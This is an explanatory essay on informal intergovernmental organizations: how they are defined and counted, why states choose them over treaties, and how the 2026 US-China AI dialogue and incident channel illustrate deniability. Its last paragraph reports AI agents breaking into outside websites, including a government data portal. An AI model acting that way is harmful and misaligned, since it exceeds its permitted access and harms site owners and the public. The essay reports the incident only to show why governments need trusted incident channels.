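# Informal intergovernmental organizations and why states have chosen them for AI

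## What an informal intergovernmental organization is

An informal intergovernmental organization is a group of states that meets regularly for a shared purpose but has no founding treaty and no independent secretariat. The best-known examples are the G7 and the G20, where the leaders of large economies meet. The earliest case scholars have found is the Concert of Europe, which the great powers used from 1815 to manage the aftermath of the Napoleonic Wars, but states rarely used the form before the 1980s. They now use such groups to coordinate controls on nuclear exports, reschedule sovereign debt and discuss responses to terrorism. In AI, the Global Partnership on AI, the G7's Hiroshima Process and the international network of AI safety institutes all started without a treaty. Political scientists abbreviate the term to IIGO and contrast it with the FIGO, or formal intergovernmental organization.

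### Two definitions built to match

The usual definition of a formal intergovernmental organization comes from the Correlates of War project, whose founders listed international organizations to test whether they affect how often states go to war. The project's dataset covers roughly 500 organizations created between 1815 and 2014. *Analyzing international organizations* (Roger and Rowan, 2021) notes that many researchers treat it as the definitive list. An organization qualifies if it rests on an internationally recognized treaty, has at least three member states, and has a permanent secretariat or something comparable, such as a headquarters with permanent staff. The United Nations, NATO and the International Atomic Energy Agency all clearly qualify.

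The standard definition of an informal intergovernmental organization parallels that of a formal one, so that researchers can compare the two populations. In a conference draft, *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)*, Vabulas and Snidal (2011) still require members to be states but replace the treaty with a shared expectation about purpose. The members must also meet regularly, without an independent secretariat.

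States can express a shared expectation in a communiqué, a declaration, a memorandum of understanding or just a website. Under the codebook for the dataset in *Cooperation under Autonomy* (Vabulas and Snidal, 2020), a group is not informal if it was set up by a treaty recorded in the UN Treaty Series, where states register their treaties. Members need not want the same thing from the group. The members of the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision all want to cooperate on supervising banks, but Saudi Arabia probably cares most about the position of oil exporters and Switzerland about the international banking done on its territory. Members need not meet on a fixed timetable, but they must expect to meet again.

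Even without its own secretariat, an informal organization needs someone to book rooms and circulate papers. In the G20, the state holding the rotating chair provides a temporary secretariat. In the Australia Group, an export-control group, Australia and France host the annual plenary sessions. The Global Forum on Migration and Development has a small support unit housed by the International Organization for Migration, a formal body that has no say over the forum. Vabulas and Snidal count all three as informal. They exclude any body that has a named secretariat at a permanent address, or permanent staff it hires itself rather than borrows from member states, because independent staff can develop aims that the members never gave them.

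### Regions on a spectrum

Both definitions describe ideal types, and few real organizations match either exactly. In the 2011 draft, Vabulas and Snidal arrange the possibilities on an eleven-step scale. It begins with no organization at all and moves through unspoken norms, one-off understandings such as the Plaza Communiqué, negotiations such as the six-party talks, and series of conferences. Informal bodies come next, around the middle. They are followed by treaties with temporary machinery (such as the international tribunal for Rwanda), groups that operate inside formal bodies, the formal bodies themselves, and finally the European Union, which can make rules and enforce them centrally. Vabulas and Snidal concede that the ordering is rough, because legal basis, staffing and rule-making are separate dimensions and a body can be formal on one and informal on another.

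Informal bodies also vary widely in how formal they are. The Proliferation Security Initiative, which the United States launched in 2003 to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction, has no legal status, headquarters or secretariat, and each supporting state decides case by case whether to take part in an exercise. The G20 has somewhat more structure because it has a rotating chair. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which had 46 member states at the time of the 2011 draft, has written guidelines for nuclear exports and holds an annual plenary. Between plenaries, its members meet in a consultative group and in information-exchange sessions. All three count as informal because none has a treaty or independent staff. But an informal body becomes more formal as its members write more formal rules, and by that measure the Nuclear Suppliers Group is closer to being a formal organization than the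 Proliferation Security Initiative is.

Formal bodies vary just as much. The 2011 draft mentions an Atlantic fisheries organization whose permanent secretariat had nine full-time workers, while the United Nations system employs thousands. Some bodies meet only one of the two formal criteria. The Asia-Pacific Group has a secretariat but no treaty, and the Euro-Group has had a treaty but no secretariat since 2009. Vabulas and Snidal list well over 200 "close calls" that they rejected, more than the number of informal bodies they counted.

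### Soft law, networks and conferences

Writers on global governance often mention informal bodies together with soft law, meaning written commitments that are not legally binding. Every informal body rests on some form of soft law, but soft law is a kind of instrument, and states can adopt it without creating an organization. Agenda 21 and the Forest Principles, which states adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio, have no members or meetings. The states in an informal body can also sign a binding treaty with one another on a particular matter. The body stays informal because the treaty binds them as individual parties and does not found the group.

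A transgovernmental network is harder to tell apart from an informal body. The term covers regular cooperation between agencies of different governments, such as police investigators, financial regulators or judges. These networks usually have no treaty either, and they do some of the same work, but their participants are less senior. Vabulas and Snidal require an informal body to involve heads of government, ministers, ambassadors or others who can make political commitments for their state. Central bank governors meet this requirement, but bank supervisors don't, and neither does a network of electoral administrators from Australia, New Zealand and the Pacific islands. Manulak and Snidal, in *The Supply of Informal International Governance*, see a division of labour in which leaders settle their objectives in informal bodies and national departments carry them out through networks.

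The Basel Committee is hard to classify as either an informal organization or a transgovernmental network. The 2011 draft lists it as an informal body but notes that it has acquired a permanent secretariat. Westerwinter, Abbott and Biersteker, in *Informal Governance in World Politics*, call it a transgovernmental network and add that such networks may operate as formally as some treaty organizations. The 2020 rule about bank supervisors also seems to exclude it from the informal category. Whether such networks are included affects any count of informal organizations, since networks are numerous. An article on the website E-International Relations reports that they rose from 25 to 141 over three decades, a larger increase than it reports for informal bodies.

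Vabulas and Snidal exclude conference series that have attendees but no members, such as those that included the Earth Summit and the Copenhagen climate conference. The organizers invite participants only for the duration of the event and may borrow a secretariat to run it. Vabulas and Snidal also exclude series with a specific and temporary task, such as the nineteenth-century conferences at which states negotiated monetary arrangements, because an informal organization has an open-ended purpose. A conference can still develop into an informal organization. The G7 grew out of a 1975 meeting at Rambouillet that the participating governments had intended as a single summit.

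### How many there are

Published counts of informal bodies differ by a factor of more than three.

| Source | Informal bodies | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| E-International Relations | 27 to 72 over three decades | The first published list, from 2013 |
| Westerwinter and colleagues | 28 in 1990, 82 in 2014 | Bodies in existence in each year |
| Manulak and Snidal | 27 in 1990, later over 140 | Growth since 1990 |
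| Vabulas and Snidal | 149, of which 94 still qualified in 2017 | All bodies found since 1815 |
| Roger and Rowan | 260 | Bodies with a non-binding founding agreement, with or without a secretariat |

The count rose from 72 to over 140 between versions of the dataset because the search widened, even though the coding rules became stricter. The 2020 version excludes bodies of only two states and groups operating inside formal bodies, both of which the earlier work included. It also requires expectations that states have made explicit, where the 2011 draft accepted an unspoken understanding. The 2011 draft lists 29 bodies. For the 2020 version, Vabulas and Snidal worked through the *Yearbook of International Organizations*, a very inclusive register, and then through lists of alliances and global summits. They also searched diplomatic sources, asked experts, and followed each body they found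 to others connected with it. They still expect to have missed some, and warn that their methods favour bodies that leave a trail, which are established ones, larger ones, and those of developed countries.

The figure of 149 is also a running total. By 2017, 19 of those bodies had ended without a replacement and 36 had acquired a treaty, a secretariat or both, which left 94 that still met the definition. Manulak and Snidal present their figures as growth since 1990, but their "over 140" looks like the number of bodies ever created, and their starting figure is 27, the same as in the count based on the older list. If so, the fivefold rise overstates the change. The figures from Westerwinter and colleagues are probably a better guide, because they cover the bodies in existence at two dates. By that measure, the number roughly tripled in 24 years.

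The number of formal bodies barely increased on any of these counts. Manulak and Snidal report that it rose from 320 to 340 after 1990 and then levelled off, while Westerwinter and colleagues report growth of about seven percent between 1990 and 2014, from 313. The contrast in growth between the two kinds of organization therefore holds even with the lowest estimate for informal bodies.

Roger and Rowan count 260 because they define informality by legal basis alone. They include any organization that states created through a non-binding agreement, with or without a secretariat, if it has a distinct identity, regular meetings, and committees or common procedures for making decisions. Of the 36 bodies that stopped qualifying under Vabulas and Snidal's rules, 21 had added a secretariat without adopting a treaty, so they would still be informal under this wider definition. By Roger and Rowan's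 count, informal bodies made up about 40 percent of all active international organizations by 2010.

Roger and Rowan defend the wider definition partly on precedent. A review of ten scholarly definitions published between 1958 and 1995 found only one that required a binding agreement, written by the founders of the Correlates of War list. Canadian legislation from 1991 covers international organizations "whether or not established by treaty". Even the Correlates of War list, despite its rule requiring a binding agreement, includes more than 30 organizations that Roger and Rowan regard as informal, including Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the predecessor of the World Trade Organization.

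The choice of definition can change research findings. Roger and Rowan reran three published studies that had relied on the Correlates of War list, adding informal bodies. In one, membership of international organizations had appeared to improve states' human rights practices, and the apparent effect was larger for informal bodies than for formal ones. In another, the relative importance of domestic and international reasons for joining organizations changed. A finding about international organizations in general may therefore hold only for those with treaties, or more strongly for those without.

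The narrower definition has a practical advantage for describing a single body because it treats the body's legal basis and its staff separately. States can give a group a secretariat without ever signing a treaty, and a definition based only on law would not capture that change.

### Four questions to ask of any body

A body's name is a poor guide to what kind of organization it is. States call their groups partnerships, processes, forums and networks without much consistency, and even a "charter" may be non-binding. Four questions are enough to classify most of these groups.

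1. Is there a treaty? A declaration, a framework or a plan of action shows that states share a purpose, but none of these makes a body formal unless it is legally binding.

2. Whose staff serve it? Officials of the current chair, or staff on loan from member states, leave a body informal. When a formal body supplies the staff, it matters whether the arrangement is permanent and whether those people only assist the members or also direct the work.

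3. Who pays? None of the definitions has a criterion for money, but the answer often reveals who could bring the work to a halt. It also bears on independence. The Indian Ocean Rim Association falls outside Vabulas and Snidal's dataset because it has a permanent secretary general who assigns work and manages the budget.

4. Who are the members? Firms and non-governmental organizations can attend an informal body or even join it, but states have to be the primary members, which rules out the World Economic Forum. The relationship must also be multilateral, so China's Belt and Road Forum does not qualify: it is one state's foreign policy initiative. And if the people who attend are agency officials with no authority to commit their governments, the group is a transgovernmental network, whatever its founders chose to call it.

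## Speed, flexibility and sovereignty: the efficiency explanation

The usual explanation for informal bodies is that they suit some problems better than formal bodies do. On this view, governments take on the burden of a treaty and a permanent staff only when a problem requires it. Ministers who want to share information about a new financial risk need little more than a regular meeting. If they want to stop one another from protecting domestic industries, they need rules that a partner cannot quietly drop. Roger (2016), in *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, calls such accounts functionalist and contrasts them with one that gives more weight to preferences and power.

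### From informal agreements to informal bodies

The theory grew out of work on agreements rather than organizations. Lipson (1991), in *Why are some international agreements informal?*, describes informal agreements as the most common form of international cooperation. They range from spoken deals to detailed executive agreements. A treaty makes a promise more credible because a state stakes its reputation on keeping it, but governments sometimes want to avoid staking it. An informal agreement is less visible, needs no ratification (the domestic approval that treaties usually require), and is easier to change or abandon. States can use informal agreements even for major issues, as the United States and the Soviet Union did to end the Cuban missile crisis.

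In 2000 Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal made a similar comparison between hard and soft law. As Koremenos (2011) summarizes their work, soft law has weaker legal obligations, less precise wording and less delegation than an ideal hard-law agreement. Delegation means giving an international body or its staff authority to act for the member states. These features do not always go together, since a group can write very precise guidelines that are not binding. Vabulas and Snidal cite Abbott and Snidal's work for the claim that states choose softer forms when opportunism is unlikely and would do little damage.

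A year later, Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, widened the question to institutions in general. They assume that states design institutions deliberately, care enough about future gains to cooperate, find negotiation burdensome and dislike risk. Their 16 conjectures link the problems states face to five features of an institution: who may join, which issues it covers, how far it centralizes tasks, who controls decisions, and how it adapts to new circumstances. For example, they expect more flexibility when states are unsure of the consequences of their actions, and more centralization when states have strong incentives to cheat.

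Formality is not one of the five features. States can centralize tasks through a secretariat and stay flexible through a non-binding text, but they have other ways to do both. The conjectures therefore don't directly predict when states will choose an informal body.

Vabulas and Snidal apply the reasoning to organizations. Their 2011 draft lists four advantages of informal bodies: lower sovereignty costs, more flexibility, more control over information, and easier negotiation. A sovereignty cost is what a state gives up when an international commitment limits its freedom to decide later. They also assume that states always prefer the weaker institution, other things being equal. This makes informality the default, so formal bodies need a special reason to exist. A government that wanted a treaty in order to bind its successors would not fit the assumption.

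### What a treaty and a staff each provide

Commitments that are easy to change are also easy to break. Guzman (2003) lists several ways states can make their commitments more credible: signing a formal treaty instead of relying on soft law, accepting mandatory dispute resolution, or setting up monitoring. Each gives a state more to lose from a violation. A group without a treaty loses the credibility that comes from legal form, but it keeps some because, as Vabulas and Snidal point out, a state that breaks a non-binding promise may find it harder to negotiate treaties later. Doing without a secretariat does not weaken the promise itself, but violations are more likely to go unnoticed.

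It is less clear how much legal form adds by itself. Koremenos and colleagues cite an argument by the legal scholar Eric Posner that it helps even when courts are very bad at deciding who is at fault. If a court can establish only that a legal agreement existed, every party loses some reputation when the agreement breaks down, whoever caused it, so every party has less reason to cheat. But legal commitments are hard to revise when circumstances change. Japan and Germany, for example, have never managed to undo the decision of 1944–45 that left them out of permanent membership of the UN Security Council.

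Most governments want to keep their own freedom of action and have some oversight of what others do. An informal body gives them more freedom but less oversight than a treaty would. Abbott and Faude (2020), in *Low-Cost Institutions*, mention the Proliferation Security Initiative, whose founders could have tried to change the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea instead. By avoiding a treaty, they kept control over their own participation but gained no authority to stop weapons shipments on the high seas.

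An informal group with no secretariat lacks a central clearinghouse for information. Koremenos and colleagues give the example of the International Coffee Organization, a formal body that collects importing countries' reports on what exporting countries have shipped. Members of an informal group could exchange such reports directly, but each would have to rely on figures compiled by governments with an interest in the result. However, staff who collect information may also publish it, and some governments avoid a secretariat for that reason alone.

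Informality saves the most effort at the start. Koremenos and colleagues define transaction costs as the costs of making and running an agreement, as distinct from the costs of carrying it out. If two states agree to build a dam, negotiating and administering the agreement is a transaction cost, but building the dam is not. Much of a treaty's transaction cost comes early, because negotiators try to anticipate what could go wrong and then need approval at home, and an informal group can skip most of that work.

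Informal groups save effort at the start but lose some of that saving later. Without a treaty, a group has no legal framework for making small changes, and members who have signed a separate binding agreement must all renegotiate it to amend it. Without a secretariat, each new chair has to take over the files and contacts. This extra work grows with the number of members. Koremenos and colleagues note that states renegotiate commodity agreements, which involve about 40 countries, much less often than the G7 countries renegotiate their monetary agreements. They also expect larger groups to centralize more.

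The size of the Group of 77, a caucus of developing countries, counts somewhat against the theory. It had 131 members when Vabulas and Snidal listed it as an informal organization in 2011. But the group meets at UN headquarters and does much of its work inside UN bodies, so it can rely on rules and services that the United Nations already provides. A large informal body with no formal organization behind it would be stronger evidence.

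Governments have reasons besides cost to dislike international bureaucracies. Koremenos and colleagues mention worries that staff will waste resources and expand their authority over time. A body without staff avoids both problems but lacks administrative capacity. Vabulas and Snidal accept that an informal body can produce joint work, pool members' resources and coordinate norms, but not that it can support members' dealings with each other or manage operations. Hooghe and Marks (2014), in *Delegation and pooling in international organizations*, explain delegation as a way to handle transaction costs, which are greater in organizations that are larger or cover more subjects. On that reasoning, a body without staff should work best when it is small and has a narrow purpose.

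This trade-off depends almost entirely on the staff rather than the treaty. A body with a secretariat but no treaty can still draft reports and organize reviews, although its members have no legal duty to keep paying for them. Members can also borrow staff. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which Vabulas and Snidal count as an informal body, operated for 47 years with a secretariat borrowed from the planned International Trade Organization.

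In a crisis, leaders may not have time for regular procedures. Koremenos and colleagues explicitly exclude crises from their theory because immediate incentives then overwhelm longer-term ones. Vabulas and Snidal include them, citing governments' use of the G8 and the G20 during the 2008 financial crisis and a conference call that the G20 states held in August 2011 when markets fell again. In 2009 the G20 states also quickly restructured the Financial Stability Forum, a network of financial officials, into the Financial Stability Board.

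Leaders who meet without a treaty need no mandate and no formal vote. If they also have no secretariat, they don't have to clear papers through a permanent bureaucracy, but they also have no options prepared in advance. They lose a stable procedure, under which every member knows beforehand who will take part and how the group will decide. States outside the G20 had no such assurance in 2008. An informal group also can't carry out much of what it decides. Vabulas and Snidal describe the G8 and G20 as building agreement that states can then carry out through the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which has staff and money. Fast informal action in a crisis may therefore depend on existing formal organizations.

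### How long an agreement has to last

The tradeoff between speed and compliance can be illustrated with hypothetical figures, which come from none of the works discussed here. Suppose governments can conclude an informal deal in 6 months, about as long as the G7's Hiroshima Process took in 2023, and then keep 40 percent of their promises. A treaty with the same content takes 36 months, but governments keep 80 percent. Assume that benefits are proportional to compliance, so ten months at 40 percent are worth four months of full compliance. Let H be the number of months from the start of talks until technological change makes the terms useless.

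The informal deal produces benefits of 0.4 × (H − 6) and the treaty produces 0.8 × (H − 36). The two are equal when:

0.4 × (H − 6) = 0.8 × (H − 36)

H = 66

After 66 months, the treaty and the informal deal have each produced the equivalent of 24 months of full compliance. The informal deal does better if the terms go out of date before then, and the treaty does better if they last longer.

When the treaty starts in month 36, the informal deal has been running for 30 months and has produced the equivalent of 12 months of full compliance. The treaty then closes the gap by the equivalent of 0.4 months of full compliance each month, so it needs another 30 months to catch up.

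Treaties also take more resources to negotiate, ratify and administer. If the extra resources are worth as much as 4 months of full compliance, the equation becomes 0.4 × (H − 6) = 0.8 × (H − 36) − 4, and the threshold rises to 76 months.

The result depends most on the gap in compliance. The table holds treaty compliance at 80 percent, leaves out the extra cost and varies only how well states comply with the informal deal.

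| Compliance with the informal deal | The treaty does better if its terms last longer than |
|---|---|
| 20 percent | 46 months |
| 40 percent | 66 months |
| 60 percent | 126 months |
| 70 percent | 246 months |
| 80 percent | Never |

The treaty's starting date also matters, but less. Each month of delay adds two months to the threshold. A treaty that took 24 months instead of 36 would overtake the informal deal after 42 months.

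The compliance gap between treaties and informal deals is also the hardest number to measure. Comparing compliance rates is not enough, because states use the two forms for different problems. States may also sign treaties that require only what they already intended to do, in which case high compliance is weak evidence of the effect of legal form. A fair comparison would require the same states to make the same promise in both forms, which they almost never do.

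The assumption that benefits are proportional to compliance is doubtful for dangerous technologies. If a single violator could cause most of the harm, 40 percent compliance might bring almost no benefit, and starting early would not help. The calculation also assumes that both agreements have the same members and content. If some states would refuse to join the treaty, or would insist on weaker terms, the calculation understates the informal deal's relative value.

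States could also use both, starting the informal deal in month 6 and replacing it with the treaty in month 36. By month 66 they would have gained the equivalent of 36 months of full compliance, compared with 24 from either agreement alone. This works only if the informal deal does not remove the pressure to finish the treaty. In this example, a 30-month delay to the treaty would cancel the advantage over waiting for it.

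### What the cases support

Abbott and Faude study "low-cost institutions", a category that includes informal bodies, transgovernmental networks, and partnerships between governments and private organizations. They give four reasons why states choose such institutions. First, the institutions are easier to create, run, change and leave. Second, this makes them more flexible and less risky. Third, they provide many of the usual benefits of treaty-based bodies, such as better information and stable expectations, though sometimes in a weaker form. Fourth, they give officials and private participants a direct role, and so their own reasons to support the institutions. This last reason concerns who gains influence, and it fits less easily with the idea that states simply pick the best form for a problem.

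They also say low-cost institutions are a poor choice where states disagree strongly over who gets what, where defection is likely, and where violations are hard to detect. Their example is international trade, which requires highly credible commitments.

The history of trade cooperation gives this only partial support. Vabulas and Snidal argue that states kept GATT minimal at first because trade involved high sovereignty costs and considerable uncertainty, and strengthened it as they learned what they gained from cooperating and wanted more enforcement. The direction of this change fits the theory, but on their count an informal body was at the centre of world trade cooperation for nearly half a century, which is a long time for an unsuitable form to last. Part of the explanation may be that GATT, though informal as an organization, handled disputes formally. As Koremenos and colleagues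 describe it, a panel could find that a country had broken the rules, and the injured country could then retaliate within set limits.

States control chemical and biological weapons through both treaties, which ban the weapons, and the informal Australia Group, which helps national experts work together on the technical side. Abbott and Faude, who take the case from the journal article that grew out of Vabulas and Snidal's 2011 draft, conclude that states created the group to complement the treaties rather than replace them. As the theory would predict, states put the ban, which some of them might want to break, into treaties and left technical cooperation to a group that can adapt quickly. The case is weaker evidence of what states do when they must choose one form, because here they had both.

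The 2013 article illustrates the trade-offs with a paired case comparison. Such comparisons can show that the reasoning fits particular cases, but not how often it fits. There was little other research to draw on at the time. Koremenos observed in 2011 that few authors had considered informality in international institutions.

A more serious difficulty is that states may choose an informal body because they cannot agree on a treaty. Abbott and Faude report that about 35 multilateral treaties were deposited with the United Nations in each decade from 1950 to 2000, then 20 in the following decade and none between 2011 and 2013. They say that states turn to low-cost institutions partly because treaty-based ones are deadlocked, even where the low-cost option is second-best. A growing number of informal bodies could therefore mean either that governments face more problems that suit informality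 or that they have fewer options for dealing with the same problems.

The efficiency theory can accommodate both, since a treaty that nobody will ratify is no use. But this makes the theory harder to test, because almost any choice will look efficient if an informal body counts as the best form whenever states could not agree on anything stronger. A useful test has to specify in advance which features of a problem should lead states to a treaty.

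### Flexible treaties and the problem of AI

Flexibility cannot explain informality by itself, because states can write flexibility into a treaty. Koremenos and colleagues describe several ways to do so. Escape clauses let a member suspend an obligation in special circumstances, such as a sudden rise in steel imports. Commodity agreements typically expire after five to seven years, so members have to renegotiate. The Antarctic Treaty has no expiry date. For its first 30 years, while the parties learned how it worked, they could change it only unanimously. After that, any state could press for a renegotiation under majority rule.

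States can also leave whole elements, such as provisions for punishment, out of an agreement, which Koremenos calls "informalism." In this sense, a legally binding treaty can still leave its enforcement informal.

A state may interpret an escape clause more broadly than the others intended, or use a renegotiation to demand a larger share of the benefits. Still, these clauses weaken the argument that fast-changing subjects need informal bodies, because rapid change favours informal deals only if treaties are harder to update. In the worked example, if the terms became useless after 48 months, the informal deal would produce the equivalent of 16.8 months of full compliance and the treaty only 9.6. But if members could update both agreements without interruption and keep them going for 96 months, the treaty would produce 48 and the informal deal 36.

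Even a flexible treaty takes time to negotiate and ratify, and states that join it give up some sovereignty by accepting a legal duty. Speed and sovereignty therefore explain informality better than flexibility does.

Applied to advanced AI, the theory has conflicting implications. Governments do not know what the next systems will be able to do or which rules will still make sense in a few years. Koremenos and colleagues expect such uncertainty to increase the demand for flexible arrangements. But some agreements about AI would create strong incentives to defect. A government that promised to limit the training of powerful systems might gain a commercial or military lead by letting its companies continue in secret, and other governments might not find out. Under the same theory, both the incentive to cheat and the difficulty of observing others' behaviour should lead states to centralize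 monitoring.

Even uncertainty about the technology does not clearly favour an informal body. Koremenos and colleagues also expect states that are unsure about the facts to gather information centrally, so that they can share the cost. Together, their conjectures seem to support having rules that are easy to change and a permanent staff that collects evidence. A treaty organization could provide both, and so could a body with a secretariat but no treaty. A group without its own staff would find this harder.

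The theory is more definite about particular tasks than about AI as a whole. States that agree on a common way to test AI systems have little reason to cheat, because each benefits from using the same method as the others. Koremenos and colleagues treat technical standards in general as a case with no enforcement problem. An informal body should be adequate for that work, and it can start sooner. For limits on what governments or companies may build, the theory predicts that states will want legal commitments and independent monitoring before they rely on one another. If governments put such limits into informal arrangements, either a treaty was unavailable or they chose the form for reasons other than efficiency.

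## Deniability and control of information

Governments may also choose an informal body to control what others can prove about their promises. Deniability is a state's ability to dispute what it agreed to, or whether it agreed, because the record is thin or ambiguous. Even governments with the time and resources to write a treaty might prefer a private conversation, because rivals, allies and legislatures could hold them to a published text.

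### How a promise stays deniable

Ambiguous wording lets two governments agree on a phrase and then explain it differently at home. Liu (2026), of the Council on Foreign Relations, gives an example from the May 2026 summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Beijing. Both sides claimed stability, but the White House presented a set of practical deals and Beijing presented a doctrine. Liu calls this "a mutually useful ambiguity". It mostly withholds information from the public and third countries, which can't tell which meaning will guide policy. The negotiators often know that they disagree, but if they don't, the wording has misled them too.

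A thin or private record can hide a promise from outsiders, even though the participants may know exactly what they promised. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, US Attorney General Robert Kennedy told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey, provided the promise stayed secret. When the ambassador brought a letter putting the arrangement in writing, Kennedy gave it back. NATO allies, Congress and American voters did not know about the promise.

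A government can also publish its own summary of a meeting without asking the others to adopt it. In a larger group, the presiding state can do this by issuing a chair's statement in its own name, as the G7 presidency did in October 2026. Any other participant can later say that the summary overstates what it agreed to. Allies who did not attend, and legislators who want to know what their government promised, can't tell from such a summary what the participants agreed to and what one side only hoped for.

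Finally, a state can leave an informal organization without breaking the law. It can stop attending meetings or answering messages, and never has to admit that it had an obligation. Its partners, whether rivals or allies, therefore can't be sure that it intends to stay. Its legislature may not notice the departure either, since the government didn't need legislative approval to join or leave.

### Who keeps the record

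The permanent staff of a formal body usually take minutes and keep an archive. If two members later disagree about a decision, officials who work for neither can produce a written record. In a body without its own staff, each delegation keeps its own notes and decides what to release, and no version outranks the others. Vabulas and Snidal expect states to choose an informal body over a formal one when they want ambiguity, among other things. They expect states to use both together when they are very unsure of each other's preferences.

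States are more willing to discuss sensitive information when they control the record of the conversation. A government that reports an accident with an AI system reveals that a company on its territory lost control of the system, and may also reveal what the system can do. It would probably rather tell one counterpart than an international office that might pass the report to dozens of members. Privacy also helps when exploring a compromise would hurt a government politically at home. It adds little when states exchange material they would publish anyway, such as methods for testing AI systems. A government that expects the other side to misreport the conversation may prefer neutral minutes.

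Ebner, Jamal and colleagues (2026) surveyed and interviewed experts for *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a student research project, and concluded that incident reporting is among the most feasible areas for cooperation in the near future, partly because participants need not share sensitive details. But their regional cases are Latin America and the African Union. Between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, even a short alert could be sensitive. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy analyst Paul Triolo says that a channel between the two governments would last only if they protected such information well.

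### From Geneva to the "Super Intelligence Dialogue"

US and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. 24 Chasa's *Пекин и Вашингтон проведоха среща по въпросите на ИИ в Женева*, a Bulgarian report based on China's state radio, says that they discussed technological risks and global governance, and that Beijing objected to US restrictions on its AI sector. It mentions no joint text or decision. According to Fudan University, these talks ran through diplomatic and scientific channels. By May 2026, when the two leaders revived the subject, trade negotiators had largely taken over the coordination because they already met fairly often.

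Chinese and US trade teams met in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September 2026. During those talks, Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent established an AI dialogue and held its first session, according to China's Commerce Ministry, as reported in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The two governments announced the dialogue and a separate communication channel for AI incidents at the end of Xi's state visit that week.

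The United States and China gave their AI dialogue different names. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Beijing's statement called it the "China-US AI Dialogue". According to the Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the two statements were otherwise similar, but only the White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

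Beijing did not confirm that last point. In Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, the Chinese Foreign Ministry says only that it "respects the US side's wording". Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* quotes the ministry's spokesman soon afterwards using another name, the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue". Chinese state radio had described the Geneva talks in similar terms, so the Chinese name suggests a continuation of those talks, while the American name suggests a new project.

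Accounts differ even on the number of meetings. According to Yeni Şafak, the US administration planned to hold inaugural talks in November, although China's Commerce Ministry had already reported a first session. The discrepancy may be a reporter's mistake, since Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* says that the White House announced a "next round".

According to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report published around 21 November, the United States and China had formally confirmed the November session of their AI dialogue for the 27th. Trump and Xi had already discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but at a leaders' meeting separate from the dialogue.

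### Two accounts of Shenzhen

The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on a limit to military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes. But in the same interview he said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Only the first statement clearly covers a drone choosing a single target.

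Xinhua, China's state news agency, gave a vaguer account. In its report, carried by Global Times as *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and always keep AI under human control. The passage does not mention military decisions, and it presents this as Xi's view, not a joint position. The White House had not released its own summary when Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* described the meeting. The main public evidence for a military commitment was therefore a television interview with a finance minister.

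KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" for AI, but did not say what they would contain or when the two countries would negotiate them. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that he said only that the two countries "could" work together on safeguards. Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* reports that at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen he had rejected any "globalist" regulation of the technology. Because there was no joint text to compare with his words, he could promise restraint to one audience and freedom from regulation to another.

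### Can two states form an informal body?

Whether a two-member body counts as an informal intergovernmental organization depends on which version of Vabulas and Snidal's definition one uses. Their 2011 draft includes such bodies, but their 2020 dataset excludes them. In the draft, they see no clear theoretical reason for the Correlates of War project's three-state minimum, and argue that anyone who sees a difference between two-member and larger bodies should have to explain it.

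Bilateral meetings seem to offer more deniability than larger groups such as the G20. If two G20 members disagree about what they promised, many other delegations heard them. A bilateral meeting has no third government to confirm either account, so each side can more easily contradict the other in public, though each also knows where a leak came from.

The dialogue fits the other criteria of the 2011 definition fairly well. Neither government has announced a treaty or an independent staff, and He and Bessent are senior enough to make political commitments. The dialogue is weakest on regularity, because by 21 November it had held only one session. A second was scheduled, which shows that the governments expected to meet again, but they had not yet met regularly. The incident channel alone would not qualify, because it is a means of communication and not a group that meets.

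### Ambiguity without a proven motive

The separate names and accounts show that the public record is ambiguous, but not that either government wanted it to be. Trump prefers the term "super intelligence", which is enough to explain the American name. Beijing said openly that it was not disputing his choice of words, so the difference in names hid nothing. The details may be missing simply because the two sides have not worked them out yet.

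What the governments did at Shenzhen on another subject is somewhat better evidence. On the day Trump and Xi met, they and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration that, Global Times reports, reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The two governments could evidently adopt a common text when they wanted one, and they published none on military AI. But the comparison is not quite fair, because Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had used the same sentence in 1985, so the three leaders did not have to draft it. A sentence about autonomous weapons would have needed new definitions, and a few hours of summit talks may not have been enough to agree on them.

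Proof of motive would require something like a draft that one side refused to sign, or internal papers that recommended vague language. Such evidence often takes decades to appear, as it did with the missiles in Turkey. A government's later conduct could also be revealing. If it used an unclear definition to avoid reporting an incident, that would show the ambiguity was useful to it, though not that it had planned the ambiguity.

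### What the partner can rely on

A state can't safely rely on a promise that its partner can deny. This matters a great deal for an incident channel, which exists to make one government believe another in an emergency. In 2026, AI agents built by the US company OpenAI broke into outside websites, including an Australian government data portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, asks how the US or Chinese government would convince the other that no deliberate attack was under way if a similar incident happened between them.

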